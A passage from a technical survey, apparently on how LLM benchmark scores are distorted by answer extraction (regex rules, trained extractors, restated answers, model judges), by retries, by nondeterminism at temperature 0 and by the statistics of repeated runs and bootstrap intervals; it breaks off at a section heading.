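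Asking a question again after an unreadable response can distort scores even when the token limit didn't cause the failure. A model that answers "B and C both fit" gets another attempt, but a model that wrongly answers B does not. The follow-up request may also ask for the letter alone, which leaves the model less room to reason.

In the half of their study that used websites, Wang and colleagues started a new chat and resent the question if a response hadn't finished after ten minutes. An answer that needed more than ten minutes could therefore never count. They didn't resend questions that a model refused.

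*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows that allowing many attempts per programming problem can almost hide a serious fault in a model. Two retrained versions of a model wrote invalid Python on 63 and 67 percent of attempts, compared with 0.4 percent for the original. A second language model judged the answers without running them. With one attempt per problem, the worse version scored 16.0 points below the original. When a problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any of 128 attempts, the gap was 0.7 points. The judge also accepted a lot of invalid code, so the extra attempts don't fully explain the small gap.

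Letting the same response continue past the limit avoids the selection problem, because the evaluator doesn't discard any attempt. If a new request is unavoidable, the evaluator should set the number of repeats in advance, keep it the same for every model, and also publish the first-attempt score. Northen and Wang also recorded whether each answer came from the first extraction call or the follow-up, so readers can see how much each model depended on the follow-up. Evaluators who combine several runs by vote also need a rule for whether an unreadable response counts as a vote.

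### Should ignoring the format count as a failure?

*PetriBench* attributes unreadable responses to the model's weaknesses in formatting and following instructions. There is a good case for this view, since the prompt states the format and most current models can follow such instructions. Software that depends on the answer would fail in the same way as the benchmark's parser. Counting these responses as wrong also means that a model gains nothing by not answering.

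Northen and Wang take the opposite view of their reasoning models' missing choices, calling the problem "an instrument artifact" because no parser can recover an answer the model never wrote. On this view, a benchmark should measure the ability it is named after, and the Llama models' chart scores under Mistral's strict rule did not.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different causes. The evaluator chose the 16-token limit, which a model that reasons first could hardly have met. But a model that leaves out its last line despite having 128,000 tokens and a clear instruction about that line has made its own mistake. Giving the model more tokens or a clearer template can help separate the two cases. If the failures then disappear, as they did when the auditors of CyberMetric removed a confusing placeholder, they are weak evidence about the model.

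It isn't always clear which explanation applies. Northen and Wang also tested 11 open models with their improved procedure, and three newer reasoning models still gave a readable choice on only 45, 35 and 25 percent of the questions. They blamed the models this time because the run had no connection errors. But the procedure had an 800-token limit, which may have been too low for models that think at length. A response can run out of tokens without a connection error, so their earlier explanation may apply here too. They withheld all three models' scores, which is sensible under either explanation.

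The choice also depends on whether the score is meant to measure usable output or the model's underlying ability. *PetriBench* serves both purposes fairly well. Its main scores count failures as wrong, but it reports missing answers and responses that reached the token limit separately, and it publishes the raw responses. When it examines whether models favour "True" over "False", it uses only the readable responses.

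Fetanat recommends publishing the share of valid answers next to the score, and this also works for short answers. If a report gives 72.0 percent accuracy over all questions and says 90.0 percent of responses were readable, a reader can divide the first figure by the second to get 80.0 percent accuracy among readable responses. Adding the 10 percent that were unreadable to the 72.0 percent gives an upper bound of 82.0 percent.

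## Using a second model to read the answer

A hand-written rule works only on wordings that its author foresaw. A language model can handle others, so evaluators increasingly use one for part of the scoring, in four main ways.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor | Question, allowed answers, response | One allowed answer, or "no valid answer" |
| Restated answer | Question, the model's own response, "Answer:" | A short new answer |
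| Fixed structure | Question and a list of named fields | Text with the answer in its field |
| Judge | Question, response, reference answer | "Correct" or "incorrect" |

With the first three, a program compares the result with the reference answer. A judge reads the response and makes the comparison itself, so it is the only one of the four that is given the reference answer.

### A model trained to extract

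Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, trained 19 open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, only to find the answer in a response. The training data held 26,900 examples, mostly real responses from about ten models, each labelled with the answer it contained. GPT-4 labelled the responses twice, with different prompts, and people relabelled those where the labels differed, along with all the mathematics responses. Yu and colleagues also reworded some endings, for example from "The final answer is A" to a sentence calling A "the most likely answer", so that the extractors would depend less on stock phrases.

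For the main test, people labelled 4,482 responses to questions from 11 tasks that the training data did not include. The smallest xFinder model extracted the right answer from 93.4 percent of them. The best regex rules, from OpenCompass, a software package for running benchmarks, got 74.4 percent, but Yu and colleagues scored OpenCompass only on questions with option letters and on mathematics. On those two kinds of question, the smallest xFinder model got 94.0 percent.

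A wrong extraction does not always produce a wrong score. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model had to say which pair of animals does not reproduce in the same way. It ruled out A and chose D, and the reference was C. OpenCompass extracted A. That was the wrong letter, but the verdict, "wrong", was right. This is why every method looks better on verdicts than on extraction:

| Method | Right answer extracted | Right verdict |
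|---|---|---|
| UltraEval (letters and mathematics only) | 39.8% | 70.0% |
| lm-evaluation-harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| OpenCompass (letters and mathematics only) | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Only the verdict affects a benchmark score, but the extraction results in the middle column still matter because the gap between extraction and verdict accuracy depends on how often the tested models are wrong. A bad extraction from a wrong response usually produces another wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged, while nearly every bad extraction from a correct response loses a point. Yu and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and 2024, which made many mistakes. With a model that answers almost everything correctly, the verdicts of the same regex rules would be about as unreliable as their extractions.

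The regex rules also produced different scores. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues report 80.3 percent with the rules of lm-evaluation-harness, 77.0 with OpenCompass and 2.2 with UltraEval. The trained model, xFinder, gave 80.2, so one set of hand-written rules did just as well on this benchmark.

Extracting answers with a small model takes little compute. The smallest xFinder model needed about 11 seconds for 200 responses on one data-centre processor. GPT-4 cost about five dollars for 800 responses and did worse, extracting the answer correctly from only 69.6 percent of the test responses. This is surprising because most of xFinder's training labels came from GPT-4. However, labels that no human checked were used only if two GPT-4 passes agreed on them, which probably removed many of the mistakes.

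### When the extractor answers the question itself

xFinder's main mistake, as the comparison with human readers showed, is to return a letter where people find no valid answer. To measure this weakness, Molfese and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 responses and checked them by hand. For one set, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept the reasoning of a real response and replaced the final answer with one that contradicted it. For the other, it wrote arguments in favour of several options at once. The 8-billion-parameter xFinder reported "no valid answer" for 1.9 percent of the contradictory responses and 10.9 percent of those with several answers. The smaller version managed 0.6 and 0.9 percent.

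The 1.9 percent partly reflects disagreement about which answer should count. Yu and colleagues define a response's answer as the one that follows the reasoning, so an extractor that takes the last line of a contradictory response behaves roughly as they trained it to. A regex would also take the last line. The responses with several answers are clearer extraction failures, because under the same definition a response with no single final answer has no answer.

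Molfese and colleagues also suspected that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself when the response didn't. They wrote three kinds of ambiguous response, none of which settled on an option, and gave them to xFinder with the questions. With one kind, the larger xFinder returned a letter for 58.9 percent of MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2 percent of those letters were correct, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. About 40 percent of these responses would therefore have earned a point without containing an answer, because the extractor answered the question itself. The smaller xFinder returned a letter for up to 96.9 percent of the questions, but only 23.1 percent of those letters were correct, which is no better than guessing.

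Molfese and colleagues designed these responses to provoke the failure, and real ones provoke it less, but it could still matter. Their annotators found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 responses they read from the prompt that asked for reasoning. If the larger xFinder handled all such responses as it handled the worst of the artificial ones, it would add 4.7 points to the score on that prompt, more than the entire 2.4-point gain from reasoning that it measured.

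### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues, who found that five extraction rules ranked the same models in different orders, propose having the tested model state its own final answer in a second step. In their method, Answer Regeneration, the evaluator sends the model the original prompt, its complete response and the word "Answer:", with its thinking mode switched off. For the clips question, the model would then write "72". For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the option letters, so every response yields an answer. The method resembles the two-step prompting that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022.

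On MMLU, each model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with the restated answers than with its best extraction rule. Jo and colleagues picked that rule after seeing the scores, so the comparison favours the extraction rules.

However, part of the gain may not come from better reading. Between 2.8 and 6.8 percent of the responses reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before the model had finished thinking, mostly because it was repeating itself. A regex can only search such a response for an answer, but a model that has to restate its answer will pick one. Jo and colleagues report how many of these unfinished responses the best rule scored as correct. At most, restating could make the rest correct too, and the last column shows this maximum gain in points.

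| Model | Best rule | Restated | Gain | Most that unfinished responses could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| R1-Llama | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| R1-Qwen3 | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 | 5.1 |

For four of the five models, unfinished responses could account for the entire gain. The exception is Qwen3-32B, for which at least 3.2 points must have come from completed responses. Jo and colleagues count the ability to handle unfinished thinking as an advantage of the method, and it may be one if the aim is to find out what the model knows. But the model is then answering the question a second time, under a different prompt, so the score no longer measures the saved response.

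They also checked by hand 300 responses where the restated and extracted answers differed. The restated answer matched the human reading far more often. They left out responses in which the model gave no definite answer or named several options, where restating is most likely to produce an answer that the response never contained.

The results on GSM8K are less clear. Restating scored higher than the best rule for four models, including R1-Llama, by 6.8 points, but 0.8 points lower for Qwen3-8B. In a hand check of the cases where the two methods disagreed, the restated answer was correct in 16.3 percent and the extracted one in 6.1 percent. Neither was correct in the other 77.6 percent.

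A different model can restate the answers. Qwen3-32B's responses scored 86.3 percent when a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters restated the answers, and 87.1 percent when Qwen3-32B did so itself. This suggests that most of the answers were already in the responses. But R1-Llama's responses scored 68.8 percent when it restated the answers itself and 72.5 percent when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B either read the responses better or filled in answers that it knew, and we can't tell which from the scores. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps, which at least ensures that any added knowledge is its own.

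The same uncertainty affects follow-up requests to more complex systems. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, evaluated LAMBDA, an assistant that writes and runs code to analyse data, on 153 questions with a single number as the answer. LAMBDA tends to end with suggestions for next steps, which makes the result hard to pick out from other numbers. When their program found no clear answer, it asked LAMBDA for the number alone, up to twice. This raised the share of runs with a gradable answer from 36 to 97 percent.

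A language model that read the original output found an answer in only 16 of the 94 cases that the follow-up rescued, and eight of those answers were already correct. In the other 78 cases, LAMBDA may have had the answer and lacked only a cue to state it. Zheng and Hsu conclude this because repeating the question in the follow-up made no difference. Their inference is reasonable, but the original output can't confirm it.

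### Putting the answer in a fixed field

Another option is to control the form of the answer, so that no one has to search for it. The evaluator supplies a list of fields and permitted values, called a schema. For a four-option question it might allow only this:

`{"answer": "A" | "B" | "C" | "D" | "none"}`

Constrained decoding can then enforce the schema. This handles label matching as well as extraction, since the model can no longer output "friction" or "Option C.", but it does not make the answer correct.

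The last value, "none", is for responses in which the model refused or reached no conclusion. Without it, the software would have to assign those responses a letter, and with four options a random letter is correct a quarter of the time.

The main risk is that the structure leaves no room for reasoning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models with two prompts, one that let them reason before a "Final answer:" line and one that demanded only that line. Without the reasoning, average accuracy fell from 73.6 to 43.1 percent on GSM8K, but only from 84.9 to 84.6 percent on the school science questions of ARC-Easy. They requested the format in the prompt and did not enforce it with software, but enforcing a single short field would also remove the reasoning.

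Asking a model to put its answer in a field at the end of a longer response restricts the model less but is less reliable. In tests by Jo and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 52.6 percent on MMLU-Pro with the instructed-format rule, which asks for an answer field, and 77.0 percent when it restated its answer.

A fixed structure therefore works best as a second step, after the model has answered freely, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found with format conversion. As with restating, the second request can produce an answer that differs from the one in the original response. Saving both texts lets someone check a sample for mismatches.

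### Judging the response against the reference

A judge is a second model that reads the question, the response and the reference answer and decides whether the response is correct, with no extraction step. Most judges are large language models with a prompt that explains the task, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller one, BERT-as-a-Judge, which has 210 million parameters. It reads all three texts at once and returns the probability that the response is correct instead of writing text. A probability above 0.5 counts as a pass.

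They trained it on about a million responses labelled by Nemotron, the larger model whose verdicts they used as the reference in their study of regex errors. The table shows the percentage agreement between each of four methods and Nemotron's labels.

| Benchmark | Regex | BERT-as-a-Judge | Qwen3-14B as judge | JudgeLM 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.2 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 59.5 |
| GPQA | 68.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 | 73.5 |
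| MATH | 73.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 45.5 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 67.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 31.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 85.3 |

JudgeLM, a model built specifically for judging, did worse than the regex on four of these five benchmarks. It scored 85.3 percent on AIME, but the tested models got only about 14 percent of those problems right, so a judge that rejected every response would score about the same. As with xFinder, high agreement is easy to achieve when most responses are wrong, which also accounts for much of the regex's 91.6 percent.

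There is some circularity in these figures, because BERT-as-a-Judge learned from Nemotron's labels and the test measures how well it reproduces them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a correction for estimating agreement with people. If $A_S$ is a method's agreement with Nemotron and $\rho$ is Nemotron's agreement with people, then the method's agreement with people is

$$A_H=(2\rho-1)A_S+1-\rho$$

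With $\rho=0.975$ and the small judge's 97.7 percent agreement with Nemotron on multiple-choice questions, this gives an estimated 95.3 percent agreement with people. The formula assumes that the judge's disagreements with Nemotron are unrelated to Nemotron's mistakes. A judge trained on Nemotron's labels has probably copied some of those mistakes, but even if it copied all of them, it would agree with people on 95.2 percent of responses. The regex agrees with Nemotron on 88.8 percent, which gives an estimate of 86.9 percent, still far below the judge.

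Human annotators make mistakes too. Of the 80 responses on which Nemotron and the annotators disagreed, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attributed 19 percent to a human reading error and 17 percent to an error by Nemotron. A third were ambiguous enough to be read either way.

BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor. When the judge saw only the response and the reference, without the question, agreement fell from 97.7 to 97.3 percent on multiple-choice benchmarks, did not change on mathematics, and fell by 5 points on passage questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues keep the question by default but note that leaving it out shortens the running time. Leaving it out could also help with the problem that Molfese and colleagues found in xFinder, since a judge that doesn't have the question is less able to solve it.

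### How judges go wrong

Some judges are strongly biased towards one verdict. Jo and colleagues asked their five models to grade answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and compared two of the judges with people on 100 responses each. Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people accepted, while R1-Llama accepted 64 of 70 wrong answers. Qwen3-32B scored 3.1 percent when it graded its own answers and 93.9 percent when R1-Llama graded them.

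The 3.1 percent score looks more like a fault in the set-up than poor judgement, because the smaller Qwen3 models, using the same grading prompt, scored the same responses at about 49 percent. A program also has to read the judge's verdict, and it can misread it. In *ScopeBench*, the parser failed on more than a thousand one-word verdicts.

Over-lenient judging is harder to notice, because the scores stay plausible. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) first used a model judge for all its benchmarks, but a check against human labels showed that the judge gave too much credit on a multilingual version of MMLU. The researchers replaced it there with exact match on an extracted letter. Their extractor accepts a leading letter or an explicit form such as "C)", and otherwise a letter that stands alone on the first line. It found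 no option in 1.5 percent of 345,600 responses, and in at most 4.2 percent for any one model.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports the opposite choice. Its team compared regex extraction and a model judge with 1,200 human annotations on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and GPQA, and chose the judge. The prompts ended by asking for the phrase "the answer is X", so the regex had a fair chance. The two teams' choices are compatible, since each tested its own judge and rules on its own responses, and neither result would transfer safely to a different benchmark.

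### Rules first, then a judge

Rules and judges tend to fail on different responses, so combining them can catch errors that either would miss alone. But tests of BERT-as-a-Judge showed that using a judge only when the regex finds nothing helps little, because the regex usually finds something.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) instead starts with a collection of small programs, each written to settle one recurring kind of disputed answer and able to abstain. GPT-5.4 Mini judges a response only when every program has abstained. Its developers built the programs from 5,000 examples of typical verifier errors and froze them before testing on four benchmarks. Because the programs can abstain, they avoid the worst fault of a loose regex, which returns a wrong number as readily as a right one.

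Zheng and Hsu measured how much each layer adds. One human annotator, who had seen the automatic grades during a first pass, judged that LAMBDA had answered 72 of the 153 questions correctly. After the follow-up requests, a rule that took the last number credited 26 percent of these 72. A rule that looked for the part of the output sharing the most words with the question credited 86 percent, and a GPT-4o mini judge credited 97 percent. None of the three credited a wrong answer, but the judge accepted only 70 answers, so its true share of false credit could still be as high as about 4 percent.

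MathArena, a platform that tests models on new mathematics problems, has gone furthest in running such a system over time. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that mathematics competitions have few problems. AIME has 30, and each model answers them four times, so misreading a single response moves the score by 0.8 percentage points. Misreading all four answers to the same problem moves it by 3.3.

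They asked for answers in a box. A parser converted each answer into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which tested whether it was equal to the reference. Software also flagged three kinds of response for a person to check: very short ones, which the company serving the model might have cut off, ones that caused a parser error, and ones in which the correct answer appeared in the reasoning but the parser had not extracted it. Gemini 2.5 Flash independently judged each answer. When it disagreed with the parser, a person read the response and corrected the parser if necessary.

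*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adds that after a formatting error, the program asked the model to restate its answer. The parser and the judge disagreed on fewer than 1 percent of answers, few enough to check by hand. This is probably the most thorough procedure described here, and it depended on using two entirely different methods to read the answers.

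In August 2026 the group replaced the SymPy parser with a model judge. By then MathArena was using questions from recent research papers, and as these got harder, the parser failed more often and needed more manual work. Dekoninck and colleagues say language models can now compare a final answer with a reference almost perfectly. The new judge gave the correct verdict on 99.65 percent of responses from all the earlier editions of their research benchmark, ArXivMath. At that rate, it would make about one mistake in every five runs of a 57-question edition. In Yu and colleagues' test two years earlier, which used different responses, GPT-4 as a judge was correct on 84.2 percent, or 88.4 percent when it reasoned first.

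The test's weakness is that the earlier editions contain the easier questions, with answers that the old parser could mostly handle. The August edition was the first to concentrate on problems that had recently been open, and the judge could be less accurate on those answers. Under the old protocol, disagreements between the parser and the judge would have revealed this. Dekoninck and colleagues still review responses and publish them all, but they describe no second reader whose disagreements would show them which responses to check.

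## Averaging and voting over repeated runs

A benchmark score can change between runs even if answer extraction is perfect, because the model may write different responses. An evaluator who runs a benchmark several times, as MathArena does, can average the scores, take a vote among the answers to each question, or count a question as solved if any run solved it. Extraction errors affect these three results differently.

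### Why runs differ at temperature 0

Repeated runs often produce different text because of rounding, even at temperature 0, where they should be identical. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Repeated runs can give different results because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes the common explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. In its test, a processor multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. A fixed random seed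 doesn't help. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draw of tokens, while the rounding depends on the hardware and the serving software.

Rounding changes the text only where two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small Qwen model when it ran each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times (0.19 percent), always where the scores of the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

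If each token had a 0.19 percent chance of changing, a 300-token response would have a 43 percent chance of at least one change, and everything after that change might differ too. In the GSM8K test, 53.8 percent of responses differed between the two batch sizes. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are affected most because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

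Evaluators who run a model themselves can remove this variation by using software that gives the same result for any batch size. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), such software ran 34 percent slower on average. People who use a model through a company's API usually don't have this option.

### The same text and the same answer

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024, revised 2025), Atil, Aykent and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much results vary between identical runs. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and without asking for written reasoning. Four tasks came from MMLU and four from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

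The raw-text agreement rate is the share of questions on which all ten responses are identical, character for character. The parsed-answer agreement rate is the share on which all ten extracted answers are the same, whether right or wrong. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreeing only under the parsed-answer rate. The table shows some results for prompts that included solved examples.

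| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, humorous name edits | 0.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, European history | 7.3% | 82.4% | 67.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 0.0% | 7.0% | 31.5% |

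GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs on the name edits, but it nearly always gave the same answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most consistent of the five models on college mathematics, but its consistent answers were mostly wrong.

Agreement across all ten runs is a strict test. A model that gives its usual answer 95 percent of the time will give it in all ten runs on only about 60 percent of questions ($0.95^{10}$).

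The best and worst of the ten runs differed in accuracy by 5 to 15 points on some tasks, but those tasks had only 100 to 282 questions. If the mark on a single question has an average variance of 0.1 between runs, the score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs averages about three times that, or 10 points. On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the same variance would give an average gap of under 3 points.

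Some of the disagreement may also come from the extractor. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that their extractor had many hard-coded parts. If the model rewords the same answer and the extractor misses it, the parsed answer changes although the model's answer didn't. In their test, no human read the outputs to tell these cases from real changes in the model's answer.

They suspected the optimisations that companies use to serve many customers at once. Llama-3 8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own machines without these optimisations, which fits the later explanation about batches.

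In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran MMLU-Redux ten times each at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, so most of the variation they measured comes from ordinary random sampling. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten runs gave the same letter. At temperature 0.3, most models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were consistent on 50 to 80 percent of questions, while three larger models were consistent on 96 to 99 percent.

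The total scores barely changed between runs. Llama-3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79 percent of questions at temperature 0.3, but its accuracy over ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Changes from right to wrong on some questions cancelled changes from wrong to right on others.

Verma found a similar pattern at temperature 0 with newer software. Each model answered five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions, both with prefix caching on and with it off. Prefix caching saves time by reusing the computation for an opening that several prompts share. The wrong-to-right column follows from the other two figures.

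| Model | Responses whose text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

None of the net changes was large compared with the variation between the five sets. The test doesn't show whether a question switched between correct and incorrect because the model reached a different answer or because the extractor could no longer extract the same answer.

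Repeating a run with the same software can make a score look more reliable than it is. When Verma did this, under 1 percent of the output texts changed. Switching to a different program for the attention step, one part of the model's computation, changed 55 percent of them and raised accuracy on 256 questions from 90.2 to 92.6 percent. That is a difference of about six questions, too few to show that either program is better.

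### What more runs can reduce

Each question has some chance $p_i$ that a run earns the point. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of these chances between questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance within a question from run to run. The average score over $N$ questions and $K$ runs then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

and the standard error is its square root. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this standard result to language model benchmarks. It treats the questions as a random sample from a large supply of similar ones. More runs shrink only the second term.

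This example uses $N=500$, $\sigma_b^2=0.15$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.0516$. The two variances add up to $0.2016=0.72\times0.28$, which corresponds to a measured accuracy of 72 percent. The last column gives the standard error if the 500 questions are treated as fixed.

| Runs | Standard error, new questions | Standard error, these questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
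| 20 | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| No limit | 1.7 points | 0 |

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent and the extractor misses a tenth of the model's correct answers. The measured accuracy is then 72 percent, and averaging more runs does not reduce this 8-point loss. With 20 runs on fixed questions, the 95 percent interval is 71.6 to 72.4 percent, which is narrow but excludes the true accuracy.

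Treating the questions as fixed removes the first term of the formula, so the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NK)$. This is the right choice for judging whether a rerun of the same benchmark would give the same score, but it doesn't measure how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks that most benchmarks are meant to measure a general ability, and that treating questions as fixed makes sense only when those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list.

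Pooling all 2,500 marks and treating them as independent is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.9 points, which is half the correct value for new questions and twice that for fixed ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs per problem. Pooled intervals were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the paper's leaderboard were too close to separate.

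Zhou and colleagues also calculated the most that repetition could achieve. Unlimited runs reduce the variance by a factor of

$$1+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

compared with a single run. Their median was 1.34, the same as in the 500-question example, which makes an interval at most 14 percent narrower. Repetition did so little because models passed or failed about 80 percent of the problems in all five runs. They used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably leave more for repetition to average out.

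Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get stable scores with fewer runs. For example, if a model's chance of answering true/false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance vanishes, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4, the old total, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Similarly, Wang found that the total variation on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8.

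To estimate the two variances, let $\hat p_i$ be the share of $K$ runs that earned the point on question $i$. Zhou and colleagues use

$$\hat\sigma_w^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i),\qquad \hat\sigma_b^2=s^2(\hat p)-\frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{K}$$

where $s^2(\hat p)$ is the variance of the shares across questions. They found two or three runs enough for a useful estimate. Wang warns against the common shortcut of running a benchmark a few times and taking the spread of the total scores. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, the shortcut's estimate of the variance was itself about 500 times more variable than the estimate from question-level marks.

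### Comparing two models on the same questions

Repeated runs help much more when two models answer the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes most of the variation in difficulty. The remaining variation is mostly between runs, and averaging reduces it.

Suppose two models each have the within-question variance of the last example, 0.0516, and the difference between their chances of answering correctly has a variance of 0.02 across the 500 questions. With $K$ runs per question, the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{(0.02+2\times0.0516/K)/500}$, which is 1.6 points for one run and 0.9 for five. Comparing the two totals without matching the questions would give standard errors of 2.8 and 2.5 points.

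Wang computed such paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. At the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, variation between runs typically contributed more to the error than the choice of questions did. The ceiling described by Zhou and colleagues applies to one model's score, so the two findings don't conflict.

Pairing can't remove an extraction error that affects the two sides of a comparison differently. The job-search company Indeed published an example on its engineering blog in July 2026. It asked models the 717 biology questions of MMLU-Pro five times each at temperature 0, both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Llama 3 8B scored 46.2 percent with the instruction and 63.6 percent without it. The 95 percent interval for the difference, computed by resampling questions and keeping both conditions together, was −19.9 to −14.8 points.

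The 17-point gap comes mainly from how often the regex could extract an answer, although the interval alone would suggest that reasoning clearly harms the model. The regex found no answer in 31 percent of the responses with reasoning and 2 percent of those without, and these responses counted as wrong. Among the responses with an extracted answer, accuracy is about 67 percent with reasoning and 65 percent without. This doesn't prove that reasoning helps, since the other responses may have come from harder questions.

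A better extractor couldn't have closed the gap, because in most of the unreadable responses Llama acknowledged the task and replied that it was ready for the question, which it had already received. Using five runs narrowed the interval but didn't make the comparison fair, because this failure kept recurring.

### Bootstrap intervals over questions and runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data already collected. For a benchmark with repeated runs, the software draws $N$ questions at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all $K$ marks for each drawn question and computes the average score. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages forms the 95 percent confidence interval.

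Indeed compared this method with alternatives by simulating five runs over 200 questions for a classifier with a true accuracy of 70 percent. A good 95 percent interval should contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time and be as narrow as possible.

| Method | Intervals containing 70% | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Draw questions, keep all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Draw questions, then draw runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
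| Draw questions, use one random run of each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Take a vote on each question, then draw questions | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Zhou and colleagues used the second method. Its intervals look too wide here because it counts the variation between runs nearly twice, and almost all the variation in this simulation was between runs. In the 500-question example, where most of the variance is between questions, it would make the interval only about 2.5 percent wider. Choosing between the first two methods therefore matters less than avoiding the other two.

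If the questions are fixed, the bootstrap should keep every question and resample only the runs. With five runs, its intervals come out about a tenth too narrow because it treats the five observed marks as if they were all the possible ones. Multiplying the variance by $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs, corrects this.

Related questions have to stay together in the draw. For example, a model that fails an MGSM problem in one language will often fail its translations too. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points on MGSM when treating all questions as independent, and 1.62 points after grouping the translations.

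Evaluation libraries calculate some standard errors automatically. Inspect, a framework for running model evaluations, has a built-in function that divides the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt{N}$, as Miller notes. That formula is correct for repeated runs only if each question enters as one average. lm-evaluation-harness computes bootstrapped standard errors for some measures. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a study of question answering in several languages, used those errors and added five sampled answers per question to cover variation between runs. A report should state the number of runs and whether the evaluator averaged them or took a vote, because readers can't tell this from the library's name alone.

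### What voting repairs

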